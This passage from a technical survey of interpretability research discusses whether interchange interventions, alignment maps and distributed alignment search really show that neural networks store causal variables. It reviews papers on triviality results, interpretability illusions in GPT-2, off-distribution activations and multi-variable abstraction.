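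Stage two covers the states that swaps create. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). After a swap of L, the L coordinate holds the source's serial number and the other coordinates hold the base's. No input produces this mixture, so stage one has not assigned it any activations, and the researchers are free to choose them. They look up the source and the base and find that the two items in the source's left pair differ, as do the two in the base's right pair. Given these two values, the algorithm outputs True. The researchers then let the mixture stand for a set of activations from which the network also outputs True. Assumption 3 guarantees at least one such set. Small enough changes to it don't change the output, so there are uncountably many, and the researchers can always pick an unused one, which keeps the map invertible.

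The finished map therefore contains the algorithm's answers, computed in advance for every possible swap. The network only has to represent different inputs differently, be able to produce each answer, and do the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

This construction weakens the inference from passing the test to having a modular world model. The coordinate for L identifies the entire input, and so does the coordinate for R. Each variable has its own set of coordinates, as the formal definition requires, but nothing about L is stored in one place rather than another. If the map is unrestricted, a perfect score therefore doesn't imply even localization, the weakest of the four senses of modularity.

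The theorem proves only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the one in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Building it would require perfect knowledge of the network and all its states, as well as unlimited numerical precision. A 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 values, so it could not hold a separate serial number for every sentence. The researchers separately tested whether such a map can be learned from data.

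### Random networks that pass

They compared three kinds of alignment map, scoring each on data not used to fit it. The simplest left the activations unchanged and searched for the best neurons by adding them one at a time. The second was the linear map used in DAS. The third was a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a small neural network whose layers can be undone exactly. A RevNet with more layers or wider ones gives a more flexible map.

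On the hierarchical equality task, the trained networks had three layers of 16 neurons each. Linear maps gave high scores for L and R in the first layer and much lower scores in the third, the same pattern that Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, scores were close to perfect in every layer.

The third-layer result probably comes from the RevNet rather than the network. After its last hidden layer, the network only takes weighted sums of the activations and picks the answer with the higher score. If L and R had separate directions in that layer, each would add its own amount to the score for True. No choice of amounts can make the total high in both cases where L and R agree and low in both cases where they differ. So the RevNet must do the comparison when it converts the swapped coordinates back into activations, as the formula for $D_2$ did in the two-gate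 circuit. The layer-by-layer pattern was some of the better evidence about where the network stores L and R, but it depends on the map being linear.

Sutter and colleagues then tried networks with random, untrained weights. In the best of five runs, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% for L and R in the first layer. Simpler maps did worse on these networks but improved as training went on.

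Flexible maps did fail for one algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on it, which is chance. Sutter and colleagues doubt this shows that flexible maps can tell a wrong algorithm from a right one, because further experiments suggested that the hidden states do encode the first object and that their RevNet was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise how difficult these maps were to learn, and mention that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the first-object algorithm, but the same networks learned maps for L and R without much trouble.

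The results for language models are more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people and one of them then gives something to the other. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, where the third letter is the giver and the fourth is the answer. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open language models released with snapshots from throughout training.

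Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it. The researchers suggest that these models saturate late in training, with their activations concentrated in a few directions, which makes the relevant information harder to extract with the map.

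These random models don't solve the task, so they violate the fifth assumption. They can still pass because the assumption matters only when a swap leaves the coordinates unchanged. In that case, applying the invertible map and then undoing it restores the original activations, so the network gives its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. When a swap changes the coordinates, the map can send the result to activations that produce the desired name.

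In the 410-million-parameter model, the outcome depended on the map. The model began to do well on the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect scores at every step, including step zero, so its score is no evidence of what the model learned. A four-layer one did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. One- and two-layer RevNets reached perfect scores only later in training. The scores of linear maps did depend on what the model learned. They rose roughly in line with its ability to do the task and approached perfect only when it was fully trained.

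This is a good reason to run the same map on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had included such a control in the first paper on DAS. They used rotations to look for L and R in frozen random networks that scored 50% on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA at all in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure.

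That conclusion is right for small networks, but it weakens as networks get wider. A very wide random layer computes a huge number of different non-linear functions of the input, and a rotation can combine the useful ones. The rotation also becomes more flexible, because its number of adjustable parameters grows with the square of the width. Sutter and colleagues got high scores from narrow random layers by using a more powerful map, while Geiger, Wu and colleagues kept the map linear and got higher scores as they widened the random layer. A linear map is much more restrictive than a RevNet, but how much it restricts depends on the size of the network.

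### An old argument about rocks and programs

Philosophers ran into this problem decades before anyone aligned an algorithm with a neural network. On an early view, a physical system implements a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the steps match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial. If an object passes through a series of distinct states, we can label its first state as the program's first state, its second as the program's second, and so on. The object then counts as running the program, because the view doesn't limit how we choose the labels.

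David Chalmers answered in his 1996 paper "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, he broke the program's state into several components and required each component to correspond to a part of the physical system. He also required the causal relations among the parts to mirror the relations among the components. Relabelling a rock's history doesn't meet this standard, because the standard also covers what would have happened if a part had been in a different state.

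Causal abstraction is a precise version of much the same idea, and it uses swaps to test what would have happened. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, one that probably affects all the earlier causal accounts too. Every algorithm still fits the network, even when the algorithm must have separate variables, each variable must have its own coordinates, and every swap must come out right. The triviality returns through the notion of a part, because requiring parts rules out little if every coordinate of every invertible map counts as one.

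### Limiting the map

One way to avoid this problem is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction in the theorem and excludes the two-gate circuit. The restriction also has some independent support, because the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums and so can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

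Sutter and colleagues are less comfortable with the restriction. They cite evidence that language models encode the days of the week on a circle, numbers on a helix, and syntactic structure in a form that non-linear methods read better than linear ones. Linear maps can handle the circle, because it lies in a plane and a rotation that gives the variable two dimensions can swap the whole circle at once. Structures that no rotation separates, such as the "onion" representations in small recurrent networks, are a problem, because if a network stored L and R that way, a researcher who allowed only rotations would wrongly conclude that it had no such variables.

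Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma", in which a restricted map can miss variables that the network has, while an unrestricted map finds them whether or not the network has them. They recommend linear maps when researchers already have reason to think the features are linear, but see no principled way to choose otherwise. Even linear maps sometimes reached an IIA above the language model's accuracy on the naming task, which suggests that the maps had themselves learned some of the task.

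One could instead allow flexible maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers debated this at length for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. Some researchers measured how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels and discounted its score accordingly. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled the matter.

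Interventions were supposed to settle that argument, because swapping information shows that changing it changes the behaviour, while a probe shows only that the information is present. The random Pythia models show that this advantage disappears when the map is powerful enough, because the map can then determine what the new behaviour will be.

Considering the map's complexity still seems worthwhile in practice, even without an agreed way to weigh it against the score. For the 410-million-parameter model, a RevNet needed four or eight layers to reach a near-perfect score at the start of training. By the end, one or two layers were enough, and even a linear map came close. This change is far more informative than any single score because it suggests that training moved the information about name order into a form that the rest of the model could use with little help. Sutter and colleagues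 share the intuition that this favours linear representations here, but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument.

A third response, from Geiger, Harding and Icard, is to keep their minimal sense of "implement". In that sense, networks do implement nearly every algorithm, and the proof shows how to construct the necessary interventions. They consider making the definition stricter by appealing either to a notion of which parts are "natural" or to an independent theory of what the parts represent. Either approach would have to rest on something beyond manipulation and control, which are all that their account of causal explanation requires.

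They instead ask more of an explanation. They think it would be hard to demand more than a successful abstraction if someone wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment. But people almost never want only that. People observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know about the rest, and they want to predict what further training will do. They also usually have only a vague idea of where a task begins and ends. A contrived map helps little with any of this. Sutter and colleagues' maps, for instance, scored poorly on names absent from the data used to fit them. An algorithm is more likely to predict new behaviour if the map picks out parts that are "native to how the system works".

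This position is consistent. But if implementation is so easy, any evidence of modularity has to come from the restrictions on the map, and reporting only that the network passed leaves those restrictions out.

### Many answers from whole neurons

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that the answer is usually not unique even if we give up maps altogether and assign each variable to a set of neurons.

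They trained very small networks on logic gates so that they could check every possibility. Their leading example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and tried every way of assigning the algorithms' intermediate steps to sets of neurons. For each assignment, they also varied which activations counted as 0 and which as 1. They found 159 mappings that had a perfect IIA and met their condition for being minimal, including some for each algorithm. This test therefore doesn't determine which algorithm the network implements or where in the network it is.

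They also tried the opposite approach, first finding a subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting its neurons. The same network contained 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, compared with 159 from swaps. Swaps may well be the stricter test, but the comparison is uneven because the 159 mappings cover only two algorithms.

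Some of these rival explanations are more alike than one would expect from the counts. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues searched all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth and found four with valid mappings. Two of them are "at least one input is true, and not both are" and "it is not the case that both are true or that neither is". By elementary logic these are the same formula, and their mappings use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 reversed. The other two formulas are also the same as each other in this sense. Both compute XOR in the second hidden layer and then check again that at least one input is true. So there are only two distinct algorithms among the four, and one is the other with a redundant step added.

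The ambiguity about location is more serious. In the same network, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could serve as the variable "at least one input is true", and swapping either one gave perfect results. A researcher who found only one of these neurons would correctly report that the network stores the variable there. But it would be wrong to infer that the variable is stored nowhere else, or that removing that neuron would remove the variable.

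The tests were also easy to pass. Two binary inputs can be combined in only four ways, which gives only 16 combinations of base and source for each variable. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time, so their mappings did not have to pass tests that swap several variables at once. Harder tests would presumably eliminate some of the 159. But researchers often rely on single-variable swaps in larger networks too, where they cannot check all the alternatives.

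Fewer than 2% of the trained networks in the experiment had exactly one minimal mapping. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training the networks to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs or making some inputs more common than others had no significant effect on the mappings. Several explanations even fitted untrained random networks that happened to compute a gate.

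Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per gate when they trained networks to compute more gates with the same neurons. Their networks had three neurons per hidden layer and computed up to six gates at once from the same two inputs. The decrease continued up to four gates, after which the change was no longer statistically significant. They had expected a decrease, reasoning that a network computing more gates has less spare capacity for alternative mappings.

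The experiments don't settle whether large language models have few or many alternative explanations for each task. These models learn an enormous range of tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but they also have enormous hidden layers, and greater width increased the number in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the final layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

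One pragmatic reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically, is that it may not matter if several explanations work equally well, because someone who wants to predict and change a network's behaviour needs only one. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

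The reply seems right for that purpose. It is less helpful for deciding whether the network has a modular world model, because that is a claim about the network's organization, and rival mappings imply different organizations. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right either. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and in testing it against several criteria at once.

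In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation. They test whether two networks work in the same way, which doesn't require choosing an algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always the closer match and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as expected if the two networks used the same algorithm.

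The first test used networks with hand-written algorithms. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01.

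Earlier studies had found that Pythia models use one circuit for indirect object identification and GPT-2 models use another. Sun and Toneva's similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Their method distinguished models much more finely than flexible alignment maps did on the same task. With those maps, a single algorithm fitted every Pythia model, trained or random. However, Sun and Toneva's method measures similarity linearly, so it also relies on an assumption about how networks encode information.

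## Whether a swap uses the pathway the network normally uses

Restricting the alignment map to rotations rules out the lookup tables described in the previous section, but a swap can still succeed without using the network's normal pathway. Copying part of a state from one run into another often creates a combination that no input produces. Later layers may then respond through connections that are normally inactive, and the network passes the test if its output happens to match the algorithm's.

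### A perfect pass through an idle unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit stores $x$ but does not affect the output, so its direction is "causally disconnected". The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so its direction is "dormant". Only the third unit, $h_3$, carries $x$ to the output.

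Let the base be $x = 1$ and the source $x' = 3$. Swapping $h_3$ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 3), and the output becomes 3, as it should. Swapping $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1. But suppose we swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The source's coordinate along $v$ is $3/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}$ times $v$:

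$$(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 1 + 1 = 3.$$

The same happens for any two numbers, so $v$ gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% although it has no component along $h_3$. The two inputs differ along $v$ because of $h_1$, but the swap affects the output through $h_2$. A swap along $v$ changes both units together, so it turns variation in $h_1$ into activity in $h_2$.

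This can also be described as two effects that cancel. Swapping along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (2, −1, 1) and an output of −1. So one direction raises the output by 2, the other lowers it by 2, and swapping both units in full does nothing. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent.

### The same effect in GPT-2

In a transformer, $h_1$ and $h_2$ correspond to neurons in a feed-forward block, and $h_3$ corresponds to the residual stream that bypasses it. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the naming task from the previous section. Earlier research found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this record to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups and appeared to contribute little.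 It has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its activation dimensions cannot affect its output.

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for name order in this block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then split each direction into a connected part, which later components can read, and a disconnected part. Later components together can read every direction in the residual stream, so there the connected part includes only what the three main name-picking heads read. The main score is the average percentage reduction in the model's log-odds preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

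| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
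| Disconnected part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping one direction in the block removes almost half of the preference, although swapping the entire block slightly strengthens it. This direction has a component with no effect of its own, yet removing that component eliminates most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect after the same kind of removal.

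The problem remained when DAS used more dimensions. With 100 dimensions in the block, the reduction was 62%, and it fell to 17% when the researchers separated the connected and disconnected parts so that a swap could no longer couple them. They also gave the block random weights, scaled to produce outputs of the usual size, and trained a direction there. This direction changed the model's preference even more than the original one had, so the original direction's success is hardly evidence of what the real block learned.

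Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Suppose some heads write a feature into the residual stream and later heads read it. Every feed-forward block in between receives the feature as input, so its neurons vary with it. Part of that variation, the disconnected component, lies in dimensions that the block's output weights map to zero. The output weights can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later heads read, and this provides the dormant component.

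A second experiment, on factual recall, used the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping along a learned direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared when the researchers swapped only the connected part or the whole block.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as an ordinary feature of distributed representations, and they begin with the three-unit network.

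The output of that network depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). The unit vector for $h_3$, (0, 0, 1), is therefore the sum of a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). According to the reply, swapping with the connected part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so $h_3$, the one unit that everybody agrees carries the signal, would fail the test.

The 20% figure comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, it transfers $x'$ in full. A footnote in the reply wrongly states that scaling would make the loss larger. The reply's conclusion still holds, because the connected part of $v$ points in the same direction and also transfers $x'$ in full. Without scaling, $v$ keeps 40%, which is more than $h_3$ keeps. Either way, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one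 in this network.

Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this example. If we rotate the hidden layer's axes so that $v$ is one of them, $v$ carries $x$ to the output, another axis is disconnected, and the third is dormant. In those coordinates, $h_3$ is the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

Wu and colleagues argue that finding a disconnected part is no reason to reject a direction. The inputs make activations vary in certain directions, and the next weights map certain directions to zero. Training does not force these two sets of directions to be at right angles, so when a network spreads a variable over many neurons, part of the pattern will normally lie in directions that do not affect later layers. Wu and colleagues add that the toy network can be seen as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. Causal abstraction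 allows several correct descriptions, as the previous section explained, and they see no need to call one of them an illusion.

They also dispute the experiments:

- An IIA of 4% for the feed-forward block, in a model that gets 91.6% of the answers right, means that DAS found nothing there. Their own work often reaches much higher scores, as it did with Alpaca.
- The log-odds measure can suggest a large effect where behaviour doesn't change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure gives a reduction of about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer.
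- Makelov and colleagues compared how strongly activations differ along the connected and disconnected parts. Such differences are correlations, and neurons that correlate well with a concept can have little effect on behaviour.
- In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The matching algorithm is merely "return the source's answer", and the direction would probably not work for other facts.

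The last objection is strong. The first doesn't explain the table, though it is right that a careful user of DAS would not report a variable at a site with an IIA of 4%. Makelov and colleagues chose log-odds because several heads share the name-order signal, so a single component could matter without flipping the answer by itself. On that measure, one direction did far more than the whole block that contains it, and the reply gives no other explanation for the gap. The argument from rotation is also weaker here. Making the direction in the block look natural would require mixing the block's neurons with the residual stream, but Makelov and colleagues point out that different components of a transformer tend to do different jobs.

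The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues reran the search, they also got 4% in the block and about 70% in the residual stream. Within layer 8, IIA rose from about 11% at the input to 48% at the output of the attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer, so the attention heads supply most of the information. No single head scored above 0%, and the score recovered only when they swapped many heads together. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and signed the reply, in its bibliography as a co-author of the original paper's 2024 conference version.

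### Activations that no input produces

The hidden state (2, 1, 1) cannot occur in ordinary operation, because $h_2$ is always 0. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such states are and when they matter.

They first prove that swapping coordinates keeps every state within the natural set only if that set contains all combinations of the values its coordinates take. The hidden layer of the conjunction network meets this condition in its rotated coordinates, but a disc of radius 1 does not. With (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base, copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet the condition. If two coordinates are correlated in natural data, some swaps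 will therefore create unnatural states.

The researchers then examined three methods in large language models: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They compared whole distributions of activations, so their results don't give the percentage of individual swaps that produced unnatural activations.

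A swap that produces activations no input produces is often harmless. For example, swapping $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 3), which no input produces, but the mismatch is confined to $h_1$, which does not affect the output. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless to many claims if it does not change what later layers compute. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

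One of their examples involves swapping a single neuron, so the danger isn't limited to learned directions. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

and the network's decision depends on the sign of $y$. In natural data $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so they cancel and the last two neurons decide. Copy $h_2$ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1), and $y$ changes from 1 to −1, exactly its value for the source. The swap passes, but $h_2$ has no net influence on the decision in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

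In another example, adding the average difference between two classes activates a neuron that is inactive for every natural input. The network gives the intended answer, A, but switches to C when a separate context signal rises above 0.75. On natural inputs, that signal would have to reach at least 1 to cause the switch. A test that kept the signal at or below 0.75 would miss the problem.

Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being made. In slides for a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" computational pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. The swap along $v$ supports only the first claim about the three-unit network.

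To keep swaps closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they collect natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. The average activation for those inputs, $h_{CL}$, becomes a target for the swapped activation $\hat h$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}\right).$$

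The two new terms reward swapped activations for being close to the target and pointing in the same direction. Adding them with a small weight $\epsilon$ brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones in the 7-billion-parameter model from the price task, without lowering IIA.

The researchers also tried a version that applies only to the variables' own subspaces, on artificial data with two known features. Replacing the usual DAS loss with this version reduced the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting maps also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on those classes.

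This is an improvement, but the method needs natural examples of every combination of values it uses as a target. Grant and colleagues also warn that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways.

### Why distance is a poor alarm

The three-unit network shows why that warning matters. Its natural states lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$. The swap that uses the normal pathway produces the state (1, 0, 3), which is 1.41 from this line. The misleading swap produces (2, 1, 1), which is closer, at 1.22.

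Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same pattern in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, matching verbs to subjects and choosing "he" or "she".

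Each alarm's score measures how well it ranked swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above genuine successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

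Their alternative reruns the model after the swap while holding later neurons within the range they show on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In the three-unit network, this would mean holding $h_2$ at 0, which cuts the misleading swap's output from 3 to 1 and leaves the honest swap's output at 3. In the language models, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A more elaborate version helped in some models, but the problem of unnatural combinations remains unsolved.

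DAS preferentially selected the planted pathways. When these pathways were present during training and visible in single neurons, they supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. These figures describe how DAS behaves when a strong shortcut exists and don't measure how common such shortcuts are.

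The results are more reassuring for unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task relied on such neurons. That figure is for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary DAS can use those directions, so 30% isn't an estimate of its error rate. The figures for GPT-2 and Pythia may be too low, because the check can miss unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

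These results limit what some current safeguards can establish. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered activations in Gemma 3 stayed within the natural range of lengths and angles. This finding and the paper's comparisons between positions in the text are good evidence against general disruption, but they don't rule out a hidden pathway. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations that are far from the natural average and labels them pernicious if they also have more than a small effect on the output. That rule would also label a swap pernicious if it worked through the normal pathway and moved activations away from the average only in irrelevant directions.

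### Comparing a part with the whole

A simpler check is to swap the entire state at the same site, which involves no learning. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping orthogonal parts of the state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping a learned part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

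In the three-unit network, swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect, while the direction $v$ contributes +2 and the direction at right angles to it contributes −2. In GPT-2's layer 8 block, the learned direction contributed 46.7 points and the whole block −8, so if the approximation held exactly, the rest of the block would contribute about −55. The check works only if the researcher compares the direction with the right set of units. Swapping all three units of the three-unit network changes the output by 2, the same as swapping along $v$, so that comparison would miss the problem.

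Such excesses are common. On the CausalGym benchmark for language models, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual loss, which keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the source's answer even after the swap has as much effect as changing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the loss so that the swap was trained to match exactly that effect. IIA can hide the excess because it counts an answer as correct however far the swap overshoots.

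An excess doesn't prove that the site is wrong, though. Swapping Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream (140.7% versus 123.6%), and there is good independent evidence for that direction.

### Where a variable can be written and where it is kept

When localizing a variable, it is important to distinguish a site where a researcher can set its value from a site where the network stores it. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) treat finding a variable and controlling it as separate capabilities and test their method for both.

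ROME, a method for editing facts, replaces one fact with another through a small change to the output weights of a feed-forward block. Other researchers had noticed that it works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction. That intervention also depends on a disconnected part. Without that part, its score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use, so its success doesn't show that the block stored the old fact. This isn't a problem for ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

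To show that a network keeps a variable at a site, researchers need evidence from ordinary runs about what writes there and what reads from it. Makelov and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence for name order in the residual stream. Of all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, only the heads already known to record name order wrote different amounts along the learned direction for the two orders. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-picking heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The direction in the feed-forward block lacks the evidence of writing, because the block's output barely reflects name order in ordinary runs.

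Even a site that passes these checks may only store or relay a result computed elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that copying a component's activations from a specialised model into its base model can restore the behaviour even if the component's own weights don't implement the capability. In GPT-2, the residual stream holds name order after layer 8, but attention heads put it there.

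## Whether several variables can be changed without interference

Even when a swap works through the network's normal pathway, it usually changes only one variable. A model of a situation has several variables, and much of its value comes from being able to change one while keeping the rest. In the equality task, a researcher can check whether swapping L changes the output as the algorithm predicts (effect) and whether the swap leaves R unchanged (isolation). The researcher can also give L and R new values from separate sources and check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives for both values together (joint behaviour). A network can pass some of these tests and fail others, and many published scores cover only effect, or effect and isolation.

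### What the theory requires

Geiger, Harding and Icard call interventions modular if, among other things, interventions on different variables can be made in either order with the same result. Any invertible change of coordinates meets this requirement, so meeting it shows only that changing both variables at once is well defined. Later layers may still respond incorrectly.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give a formal definition that does cover the response, which they call interchange abstraction. It uses the same kind of alignment between the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ as constructive abstraction, with $\tau$ again translating states. The researcher picks any sets of variables $S_1, \dots, S_n$ that have no member in common, runs the network on a base $b$, and gives the part belonging to each $S_j$ the state it has on its own source $s_j$. The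 result must match the algorithm:

$$\tau\big(N_{S_1\leftarrow s_1,\,\dots,\,S_n\leftarrow s_n}(b)\big) = A_{S_1\leftarrow \tau(s_1),\,\dots,\,S_n\leftarrow \tau(s_n)}\big(\tau(b)\big).$$

Benchmarks that swap one variable at a time cover only a small part of the possible swaps. With two intermediate variables, there are four kinds of swap: the first variable alone, the second alone, both using values from the same source input, and both using values from different source inputs. With ten variables, there are 678,569 kinds, not counting the choice of inputs.

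Interchange abstraction is still weaker than constructive abstraction, because it sets each part only to states that the part takes when the network runs. In an example that Lorenz and Tull take from earlier work, 99 people vote on a petition, and the simpler model keeps only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. Suppose one group always votes as a bloc. It then has 0 or 33 yes votes in every run, so no interchange intervention can set its count to 12, and a system that mishandled 12 would still pass. Constructive abstraction covers that case. Interchange abstraction does cover every combination of group states taken from different runs, including combinations that never occur together in one run.

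Lorenz and Tull also define a version for directions, which first applies an invertible change of coordinates. They point out that earlier papers used swaps of this kind without defining the corresponding relation between network and algorithm. Their strongest notion, mechanism-level abstraction, requires each mechanism of the algorithm to match a definite arrangement of the network's components. Meeting this requirement is much closer to having separate mechanisms than anything a swap tests, but they leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

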